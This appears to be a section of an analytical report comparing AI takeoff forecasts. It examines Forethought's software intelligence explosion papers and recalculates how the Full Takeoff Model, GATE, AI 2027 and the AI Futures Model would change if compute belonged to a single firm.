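The AI Futures Model lets the leading company keep adding chips during takeoff. Two papers from Forethought exclude that growth and consider what better software could achieve alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast and how large the acceleration would be. The approach comes from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model but leaves out the rest of the economy.

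Both papers use the name ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) for AI that can do every task in AI research. "Software" means every source of progress except compute, including algorithms, training data, prompting and the tools built around a model.

### When progress accelerates

Each improvement in software speeds up AI research, but researchers find the easy improvements first. The returns to software research, r, measure which effect is stronger.

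Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work so far and r is 2, so software doubles twice whenever the total doubles. Software next doubles at 141 units and again at 200. The first doubling takes 41 units of work and the second takes 59, but the second has twice as much AI labour, so it takes only 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, the total must reach 400 units for the first doubling and 1,600 for the second. The second doubling then needs four times the work from twice the labour, so it takes twice as long as the first.

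At r = 1, the two effects cancel, and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, which they measure by the number of human researchers in the field. Their evidence on software improvement comes mostly from language models. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson shorten this to 6 months because Epoch AI's estimate leaves out gains made after the main training run.

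A cruder estimate of r uses algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson say to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

Such figures leave out some gains. Improvements to training multiply with improvements in how a finished model runs, and new capabilities matter more than more efficient versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for r before considering hardware is between 1 and 4. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors, so a value in this range wouldn't be unusual for computing.

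### Why the amount of compute drops out

Davidson and Houlden write the relation out in full. With AI doing all the research, their equations reduce to

growth rate of S = constant × C^(λ(1−α)) × S^(λα−β).

S is the level of software and C is experiment compute. The exponent α is the weight of research labour relative to experiments, λ is the parallelisation exponent, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Forethought defines r as λα/β. When r > 1, λα exceeds β, so the exponent on S is positive and growth speeds up as S rises.

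C appears only as a multiplier. A laboratory with ten times the chips improves its software faster at every stage, but the time each doubling takes shrinks or grows by the same proportion as at a smaller laboratory. The chips that run the AI researchers are part of the constant, so they don't affect the condition. With the paper's central values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), growth is proportional to C^0.3 × S^0.05, and r is 1.2.

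The growth of compute is harder to remove, because all the evidence on r comes from a period when researchers had more chips every year. More chips let them run more experiments and try algorithms that work only at large scale. Each new scale may therefore have brought new easy discoveries, which would run out on fixed hardware.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson still lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", though they aren't confident either way.

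The time needed to train new systems could also slow progress. If every advance has to wait for a two-month training run, progress can't speed up much. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each software gain to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, a developer could cut the length of a run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable system.

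Eth and Davidson compare the number of AI copies one developer could run with the number of human researchers worldwide. They calculate that the compute used to train a frontier system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. Hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research, but most don't work on the most advanced systems. So one developer's chips would give it more researchers than the whole field has today. Eth and Davidson guess that software might then double every month or two, compared with every six months before, and every few days if an explosion followed.

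### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden turn this into a simulation that draws four parameters at random. Three of them largely determine the results. The fourth, p, is how many times the pace of software progress doubles each time research labour doubles.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
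| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra research labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Forethought defines ASARA more exactly, as AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 such systems, and its research labour would rise 900-fold.

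The speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected AI progress to be about 5 times as fast on average, as in AI 2027's survey. Davidson and Houlden likewise double this to 10 for software alone. When the five researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the resulting speed-up was 28 times.

Another estimate, 21, comes from AI 2027's poll about working with a tenth of the compute. It matches the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland had calculated before adjusting for quality. The equations above give about 15, which is 5.5 for faster thinking multiplied by 2.8 for extra copies. Davidson and Houlden also cite AI 2027's fivefold speed-up for the superhuman coder, which may be about as capable as ASARA.

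Their median of 8 is lower than all of these estimates except the last. They chose it because weaker AI systems would have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

### Whose pace, and how many chips

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, "ASARA is deployed internally within an AI developer", and afterwards "the compute used for AI R&D remains constant over time". The compute therefore belongs to one developer, but the equations depend only on its amount staying constant.

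Davidson and Houlden measure the speed-up relative to "the recent pace of software progress", but don't say whether this is one laboratory's pace or the whole field's. AI replaces staff at a single company, but the recent pace, a doubling every 3 months, is based on Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for the whole field, which they shorten to allow for gains after training and for better capabilities. The simulation thus applies the field's rate of progress to a single developer with an unstated number of chips. That is reasonable if the company could have progressed as fast without its rivals' discoveries, but neither paper argues that it could.

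Davidson and Houlden come closest to stating an amount of compute in what they call "a very toy calculation", where they assume that the developer trains ASARA with 10^28 FLOP. This is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest laboratory could manage by the end of the decade. In a footnote, they add that running ASARA on the same compute, at 10^21 operations a second, would give the developer the equivalent of a million people, assuming the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That is close to 1,000 researchers multiplied by 900.

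At that rate the training run would take about four months. It would need about 500,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, or 1.3 million at 40% of peak. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, so the fleet would be about the size of one leading developer's. The 10^28 FLOP affects only the estimate of how far software is from its limits, and the simulation doesn't use the fleet size as an input.

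### How r changes between 1.4 and 4

For r, Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times.

Forethought doubles r to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. It then makes two reductions for fixed hardware, lowering r to 3 because experiment compute doesn't grow and to 1.7 because there are no new hardware scales to explore. The second reduction is based on the difference between Epoch's 9-month doubling time for image recognition and OpenAI's 16 months, which OpenAI measured at a fixed level of capability. Finally, Forethought lowers r to 1.2, assuming that returns will worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits.

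The final value of r is close to the starting one, but the adjustments in between are large and based mostly on judgement. The two adjustments for fixed hardware reduce r by more than half, so the assumption of constant compute strongly affects the result. Davidson and Houlden draw r from a log-uniform distribution that puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the basis for their statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate.

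### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits is the least certain parameter. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years, so an ASARA trained with 10^28 FLOP would be 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

They then estimate that the best possible learning would be another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. The largest part of this gap comes from the brain seeing very little data for its size. If the rules for training language models applied to brains, the right balance of size and data could save four to five orders of magnitude of compute. Other gains include better teaching material (3 to 300 times), freedom from the physical constraints of neurons (3 to 100 times) and "fundamental improvements" in the brain's learning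 algorithm (3 to 30 times).

One reader of the paper asked online why the last range wasn't 300, or 3 million, and complained that the mathematics looked far more rigorous than the evidence behind it. Davidson agreed that this range was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, then had others review the guesses. He defended the model as four lines of code that make his assumptions easy to change, and pointed out that the evidence on r was better. But he conceded that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the simulation's, and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its question.

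The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the initial speed-up, because much of that evidence comes from small surveys. But wider ranges wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more cautious. Another reader noticed that the high guesses for the brain added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 in the original text. Davidson and Houlden had cut the total to 10 to avoid counting the same gains twice. When Davidson raised this upper bound to 16, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points.

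### One path through the simulation

Two rules produce each path. After every doubling of software, the time for the next is

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

and r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limit.

With the median values, software that used to double every 3 months doubles in 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days, once the company deploys ASARA. Davidson and Houlden count a year of past AI progress as two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The median limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, and r falls by 0.0136 with each doubling.

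| Doubling | r at the start | Days it takes | Days since ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.4 | 43 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 153 |
| 25th | 0.87 | 9.7 | 233 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 |

On this path the acceleration is mild. Doubling times shorten by about a quarter over five months, then lengthen again once r drops below 1. The company still completes 35 doublings in just under a year, which is 4.4 years of AI progress at the old rate, and most of that comes from the initial eightfold jump. If the jump were fourfold, every duration in the table would double.

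A high r matters more for the extreme outcomes. According to the paper, at r = 2.5 the pace doubles with about every five doublings of software, so the acceleration soon outweighs the initial jump.

### Results

Davidson and Houlden report how much progress would fit into a short period:

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
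| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The stronger level is defined by an amount of progress rather than an ability, so this isn't a takeoff duration in the same sense as the other models'. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or the improvement from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Since the company would start with systems that match its own researchers, Davidson and Houlden expect it to finish with AI well beyond human ability in many fields. They estimate about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

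Forethought also tried two variants. Shortening training runs as progress accelerates hardly changes the results. Having the speed-up build gradually over five years raises the chance of ten years of progress within one year from 17% to 32%. They attribute the rise to more favourable values for r and the limits, which they use because this simulation begins earlier. Compute grows only in this gradual variant, rising 4,096-fold over the five years before levelling off, but the starting amount is again unstated.

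The paper holds compute constant as a deliberately conservative choice. A reader asked why it left out growth, since developers were multiplying their compute two- to fourfold every year. Davidson roughly calculated that if compute kept contributing what it does now, it would add half a year of progress per year, so 4 years of progress in one year would become 4.5. More compute would also speed up software research, and he guessed that including this effect would raise the total addition to a full year.

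The reader thought this was too low, because progress under full automation should be almost proportional to compute. Davidson agreed about the pace, because extra chips would train more capable AI researchers and run more of them. Tripling compute might therefore make progress two to three times as fast. But he expected a smaller effect on the year's total progress, because the explosion would run out of easy improvements sooner. For example, a company might make ten years of progress in six months instead of a year, but only about eleven years of progress by the end of the year.

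Neither paper models where the training data would come from. A reader pointed out that recent progress had used up a large stock of existing text, and that AI researchers, however many there were, could not find another stock as large as the internet. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He suggested that AI systems might make up for the lack of new text by writing better-targeted training material.

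### Could a shortage of experiments stop it?

In Davidson and Houlden's equations, unlimited research labour can produce unlimited progress on a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI had challenged this assumption before the paper appeared, arguing that a shortage of experiments would hold back the extra researchers.

Davidson restates the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with the standard CES formula:

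pace of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. When ρ is below zero, the pace can't exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's, however large L becomes. Epoch cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The table also shows the formula's result for the 900-fold increase in labour that defines ASARA.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Maximum pace with unlimited labour |
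|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

With Epoch's value, progress could never be more than six times as fast as today, and diminishing returns would soon slow it down.

Davidson considers the manufacturing estimates a poor guide. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days.

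He also finds the implied maximum speeds too low to believe. He thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, by designing better experiments, stopping them early and running them at smaller scale. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He adds that it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid the bottleneck, and that some routes, such as building better tools around existing models, need few large experiments.

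A further reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, such as those using 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson responds that software progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

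That response depends on counting the whole world's chips. A single laboratory can always run a hundred experiments that each use 1% of its compute, however fast its compute grows, so its number of near-frontier experiments didn't fall. The sceptic would therefore also have expected steady progress. The historical evidence supports Davidson better if laboratories learn from one another's experiments than if each depends on its own.

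Another reader objected that Davidson and Epoch both set compute and labour to 1, which assumes that the two are in balance today. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because compute has been growing much faster than the number of researchers. The reader imagined a world with the same chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one. In that world, the formula with ρ at −0.2 would cap progress at 32 times that person's pace, a limit that today's companies have presumably passed already. So the maximum depends on how many chips each researcher has at the start, which differs between companies.

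Davidson's own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that compute would make little difference early in the explosion but could stop it later, once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. His view of the early stage seems too optimistic, because by the formula a ρ of −0.2 already cuts the pace to a third when labour has grown only 900-fold. An initial speed-up of 10 is still close to the median that he and Houlden later chose, so their simulation starts at a plausible speed even if a bottleneck exists. However, their equations may make the later doublings too fast.

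He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute in under a year without new hardware. In the August paper's units, that is five years of progress in one year. The simulation's probability for it must lie between the 20% for ten years of progress in one and the 60% for three, so the two estimates overlap, though the earlier one extends lower.

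*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) later extended the argument beyond software. It simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The feedback behind this growth runs through the whole economy, so the result isn't evidence about one company with a fixed number of chips.

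Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. The strength of the compute bottleneck is an obvious thing to test, since a laboratory could give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much progress each makes.

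## Which takeoff durations change most when the compute belongs to one firm

The five models differ in whose chips they use, and also in what they measure.

| Model | Whose compute | Which chips count | Can the share grow? | What the duration measures | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | The world's | Discrete GPUs in the median case | The largest run's fraction of world compute rises to about 10% | From AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them | Median of 2.9 years (3.6 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*) |
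| GATE | The world's | AI hardware | A planner sets the fraction for training each year, with no cap | From AI that can do 10% of all tasks to AI that can do 100% | No single figure; growth effects arrive over roughly a decade |
| AI 2027 | One company's | AI chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100 | Yes, from 5% to 20% by the end of 2027, but the takeoff forecast holds the company's chips fixed | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median of about 1 year |
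| AI Futures Model | One company's | The company's AI chips | The company's total grows, but its share isn't an input | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Median of 5 years with Lifland's parameters |
| Forethought's papers | One developer's, amount unstated | Unstated | No, compute stays constant | How many years of past progress fit into one year | About a 60% chance of at least three |

This section ranks takeoffs by how many times as long each would last if its compute belonged to one firm. A comparison in years would mostly reflect differences between the modellers' definitions. The recalculations are this report's own, based on the modellers' published figures. The firm in the examples has 12% of the world's compute, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

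The definition of an AI chip has little effect on the estimated size of the leading company's fleet. Dean sets the threshold just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021. A lower threshold would add older chips to the world total but reduce the leading company's share, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. The definition has a large effect only where a model uses a fixed fraction of the world total, as the Full Takeoff Model does with its 10% ceiling.

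### The share rule

The effective compute in the largest training run is

E = s × W × S,

where W is world compute, S is software efficiency and s is the share of world compute that goes into the run. If takeoff lasts from the moment E reaches E₁ until it reaches E₂, then the growth it requires is

E₂ / E₁ = (s₂ / s₁) × (W₂ / W₁) × (S₂ / S₁).

When the developer's share is the same at the start and end of the takeoff, s₂ / s₁ equals 1 and drops out. A developer that always has an eighth of the world's compute reaches both levels later than it would with all of it, but world compute and software still have to grow by the same factor between the two.

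For example, a developer with an eighth of the compute has 0.9 orders of magnitude less. If its effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches each level about eight months later, so takeoff takes the same amount of time.

The delays are equal only if growth is steady. Suppose AI has sped up everyone's research, so that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year around the weaker level and by two around the stronger one. The smaller developer then reaches the weaker level about eleven months late and the stronger one about five months late, so its takeoff is five or six months shorter than the model's. If growth is slowing, as the AI Futures Model assumes for compute after 2030, the smaller developer's takeoff is longer.

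The duration does change if the firm's share of compute changes during takeoff. A rise from 5% to 20% supplies 0.6 orders of magnitude of the growth that takeoff needs, and a fall by the same factor adds 0.6 orders of magnitude to the growth that chips and software have to supply. The duration also changes if having fewer chips slows the growth of S.

### The research rule

Suppose a laboratory's chips stay fixed at C and AI systems do all its research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so research effort is proportional to S × C, and

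growth rate of S = k × (S × C)^λ × S^(−β).

Here λ is the parallelisation exponent, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Adding up the time that the laboratory spends at every level between S₁ and S₂ gives

time = (1/k) × C^(−λ) × ∫ S^(β−λ−1) dS, from S₁ to S₂.

The integral doesn't contain C, so the time between any two levels of software scales as C^(−λ).

If λ is 0.5, an eightfold cut in compute makes progress 2.8 times slower, so four months becomes about eleven. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, which would stretch the four months to about fourteen.

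Their own equation gives a smaller effect because its exponent on compute is λ(1 − α), or 0.3 with their central values. That exponent is right if the laboratory loses experiment compute but can still run as many AI researchers. A firm with an eighth of the chips would normally have less experiment compute and run fewer AI researchers. The reduction in researchers adds λα, also 0.3, to the exponent, which brings the total back to 0.6.

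Other estimates of how much research depends on compute give a wider range. The last three columns are this reference's arithmetic.

| Source of the estimate | Exponent on compute | Slowdown from an eightfold cut | Four months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of six researchers about working with a tenth of the compute | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 6 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, experiment compute only | 0.3 | 1.9 times | 7.5 months |
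| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment for frontier laboratories | 0.4 | 2.3 times | 9 months |
| Round number for illustration | 0.5 | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, all research compute | 0.6 | 3.5 times | 14 months |
| The AI Futures Project's simulations | 0.78 | 5 times | 20 months |

The polled researchers imagined doing their own work with fewer chips. In an automated laboratory, AI researchers would be plentiful and chips scarce, so losing chips would probably hurt research more than the poll implies.

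The bottom row comes from the most direct published test of the rule, in which the AI Futures Project cut a simulated company's compute tenfold and progress became about six times slower. An exponent of 0.6 would give only a fourfold slowdown, because it leaves out the loss of training compute. It is therefore probably too low for a firm that has to train each new system with its smaller supply of compute.

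The research rule corrects a pace of progress that depended on more chips than the firm has. If a modeller measured the pace at one laboratory, using that laboratory's chips, the figure already reflects the number of chips available, and applying the rule would count the shortage twice.

### Replacing a world total

In the Full Takeoff Model, the largest training run can use up to 10% of the operations that the world's chips could perform in a year. A firm with 12% of those chips would use 4% of the year's operations (12% × 4/12) if it used them all for a four-month run. If it instead trained all year on 40% of its chips, the fraction Dean assumes for 2025 and 2026, it would use 4.8%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute would be about 25% larger if it included the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't control those chips and can't train on them.

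Lowering the ceiling from 10% to 4% reduces the firm's maximum compute by 0.4 orders of magnitude. At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, the combined rate in the model's median takeoff, the firm would need about four months to make up the difference, which would lengthen a 2.9-year takeoff by about a tenth.

The firm loses these four months only if the ceiling stops the largest run's share of world compute from growing during takeoff. If the run would have reached 10% before takeoff began, its share is constant during takeoff in both cases, so under the share rule the duration doesn't change. The duration also doesn't change if AI can do every cognitive task before the run reaches 4%. The firm loses all four months if the run would have grown from 4% to 10% during takeoff.

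The lower ceiling adds more time when other sources of growth are weak. In Davidson's simplified calculation, which leaves out AI's help with research, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years with a 10% ceiling and about nine with a 4% ceiling. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI reaches the stronger level in 2.9 years, before the fraction rises to 10%. A 4% ceiling is reached after about two years and lengthens takeoff by about a quarter, to 3.6 years.

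The ceiling still isn't one of the model's more important assumptions. Davidson moved each parameter from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value, and the ceiling was not among the seven he listed as mattering most for takeoff speed. The compute needed to train AGI came first and the size of the gap second, followed by how much effort parallel research wastes and the returns to software research.

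Two of the top four parameters concern research, where the model caps AI systems at 10% or 20% of the world's compute. OpenAI's research and development used about 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so using one firm's compute as the input cuts research compute by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3, much less than eightfold.

With an exponent of 0.6, software would improve 1.4 to 2.1 times more slowly. In the median takeoff, software's contribution would fall from 0.8 orders of magnitude a year to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the combined contribution of chips, spending and software would fall from 1.3 to between 0.9 and 1.1. The lower ceiling would also raise the total these three have to supply from 3.5 orders of magnitude to 3.9. Takeoff would then last 3.6 to 4.4 years instead of 2.7, or 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

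This calculation uses one average rate for the whole takeoff, although AI speeds up research as takeoff proceeds. It also gives the firm all the world's human researchers and leaves out any loss of ideas if rival laboratories stopped sharing theirs. Correcting either of these last two simplifications would make takeoff longer. If the laboratories keep learning from one another as freely as the model assumes, the only correction is for the lower ceiling, and takeoff lasts about 1.1 times as long.

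The stronger level itself doesn't need correcting for one firm's share of the compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* requires enough chips to replace every worker, but one developer doesn't have to supply them all. Even if one developer did have to, 12% of the model's chips could run more than a trillion copies of AGI.

Davidson also thinks superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, mainly because AGI would increase software research more than tenfold. That forecast depends more on software than the three-year median does, but ownership of the compute may not matter more to it. The example he uses to explain such fast progress needs only about 3% of the world's chips for AI researchers, and a firm with 12% could supply that.

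Putting a single firm's compute into GATE makes little sense because the model's compute stock runs the AI systems that do the whole economy's work. Reducing that stock to 12% would leave out the other 88% of the chips, which other companies own and use to run AI.

One firm could train a model and the rest of the world's chips could run it, so a modeller could limit only training compute, D, to the firm's share.

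If D were always an eighth of what the planner chooses, the largest training run would be 0.9 orders of magnitude smaller. While automation was under way, the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do at any given date would be about 14 percentage points lower. Letting AI think for longer wouldn't make up the difference, because GATE already allows the most extra thinking assumed to be possible.

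In GATE, the time from when automation begins to spread until full automation would hardly change for a firm with an eighth of the training compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. If that means full automation, the largest run has to grow from 5 × 10^25 to 10^34 FLOP in nine years, an average of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the firm would reach both points about a year later than it would with all the training compute. This arithmetic doesn't account for how a real planner would change its investments in response to the limit. *GATE* leaves simulations of other market structures, including different markets for compute, to later work.

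### Models that already use one company's chips

AI 2027 already models a single firm, whose share of world compute grows. If that share stayed flat, the 40-fold compute growth that Dean forecasts for the leading company would be tenfold. A company that stayed at 5% would have 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 20 million.

Most of the effect comes before takeoff. OpenBrain has about 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, when it develops the superhuman coder. If it held only 5% of the world's stock, that stock would have to be 140 million for the company to have as many. In Dean's forecast, the stock reaches 100 million at the end of 2027, after which a shortage of silicon wafers slows the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. The stock would pass 140 million around the middle of 2028, so the company would get its 7 million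 more than a year late. This calculation shows how much the forecast relies on a growing share, but it isn't a prediction, because OpenAI's share had already risen well above 5% by the end of 2025.

OpenBrain's share of world compute barely changes during takeoff. Dean puts it at 16% for the training run that starts in March 2027 and 18% for the one that starts in August, a gain of 0.05 orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast leaves out even this gain, so the one-year median needs no correction for ownership.

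It would need one for a smaller company. If a developer built the superhuman coder on schedule with a third of OpenBrain's chips, the one-year takeoff would lengthen to between 15 and 19 months, using exponents of 0.22 to 0.4 from the poll and from Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment to it.

The AI Futures Model doesn't need an ownership correction either, but a change in the company's share of compute could affect its takeoff, because the company keeps adding chips throughout. In Thomas Kwa's approximation of the model, the company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. World sales of AI chips have been growing at about the same rate, so the approximation implies a roughly flat share over the long run. If the company kept gaining share, takeoff would be shorter. The direct effect might be modest, since *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that most of the progress towards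 AGI in its simulations usually comes from software.

This model's duration also depends more than any other model's on how many chips the company has, since a tenfold cut in chips slows takeoff sixfold. Using a single firm's compute would still not change the duration, because the model already describes the leading company.

### Forethought's missing number

Forethought's simulation doesn't use a chip count, so there is no figure to replace with one firm's. Its initial speed-up describes one company, but it multiplies a pace of software progress, one doubling every three months, that comes from estimates for the whole field.

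If the field needed all of its compute to achieve that pace and the company has an eighth of it, then with an exponent of 0.6, everything after full automation takes 3.5 times as long. On the simulation's median path, the company makes three years' progress in about seven months. With an eighth of the compute, it would need just over two years. With an exponent of 0.3, it would need about 14 months, which is still longer than the one year in the headline claim.

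The published odds allow a better calculation than the median path, which is only one of many. If a company progresses three times more slowly on every path, its chance of making a given amount of progress within a year equals the original chance of making it within four months. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, so the slower company has about a 40% chance of it within a year, down from about 60%. The chance of ten years' progress within a year falls from about 20% to about 10%.

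With an exponent of 0.6, cutting compute about sixfold triples the duration. This lowers the odds in the main result by only about 20 percentage points, because the simulation already allows for initial speed-ups from 2x to 32x.

The same calculation applies to the comparison with AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the scenario's median takeoff is roughly equivalent to ten years of progress in 13 months, and give about a 20% chance that the takeoff they model would be faster. For a company three times slower, the chance would be closer to 10%.

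An eighth is probably too small a fraction to use, because many of the world's AI chips recommend videos or run finished models for customers and have contributed little to better algorithms. OpenAI had 28% of the combined compute of the five best-resourced developers at the end of 2025. If those five produced most of the field's progress, the compute input is cut 3.5-fold, and with an exponent of 0.6 the company progresses 2.1 times more slowly.

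It is also possible that no correction is needed. A leading laboratory's software has to improve about as fast as the field's, or the laboratory wouldn't stay in the lead. Three months may therefore be a fair estimate of how long one laboratory takes to double its software with its own chips, though some of the ideas may have come from rivals. This seems more plausible than assuming the laboratory's pace depended on every AI chip in the world, so the true correction is probably closer to none than to 3.5-fold.

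Davidson and Houlden simulated initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32, and in their model halving the initial speed doubles the length of the whole explosion. Under the research rule with an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress fourfold, which would reduce the median company's initial speed-up from 8 to 2. The run with a speed-up of 2 therefore also shows how long the explosion would take if that company had a tenth of the compute originally assumed.

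### The ranking

The ratios in this table are this reference's own arithmetic.

| Rank | Model | Duration with a single-firm input, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forethought's papers | 1.9 to 3.5 if the starting pace depended on the whole world's compute; 1 if one laboratory could have achieved it alone |
| 2 | Full Takeoff Model | 1.3 to 1.6; about 1.1 if laboratories keep sharing their results |
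| 3 | AI Futures Model | 1, though a changing share during takeoff would alter it |
| 4 | AI 2027 | 1, because the forecast holds one company's chips fixed |
| Unranked | GATE | About 1 if only training belongs to one firm; otherwise the question doesn't make sense |

Forethought's first place is the least certain position in the ranking. If one laboratory could have doubled its software every three months without anyone else's compute, Forethought's papers would rank last and the Full Takeoff Model first. The two could also swap places if the five leading developers produced the field's progress and the company lost only experiment compute, because Forethought's multiple would then be about 1.5, which is within the Full Takeoff Model's range.

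The order might also differ for the fastest takeoffs in the Full Takeoff Model, which depend on a quick rise in the largest run's share of the world's chips. Davidson's aggressive scenario lasts 0.4 years, or about five months. If the lower ceiling added four months, takeoff would last almost twice as long.

All of these corrections shrink as the leading developer's share grows. With 20% of the world's chips, a four-month run could use 6.7% of the world's compute for a year, and the lower ceiling would make a difference of less than two months. With 30%, the run could reach the original 10%, and the ceiling would make no difference. At that share, with an exponent of 0.6, Forethought's duration could at most about double.
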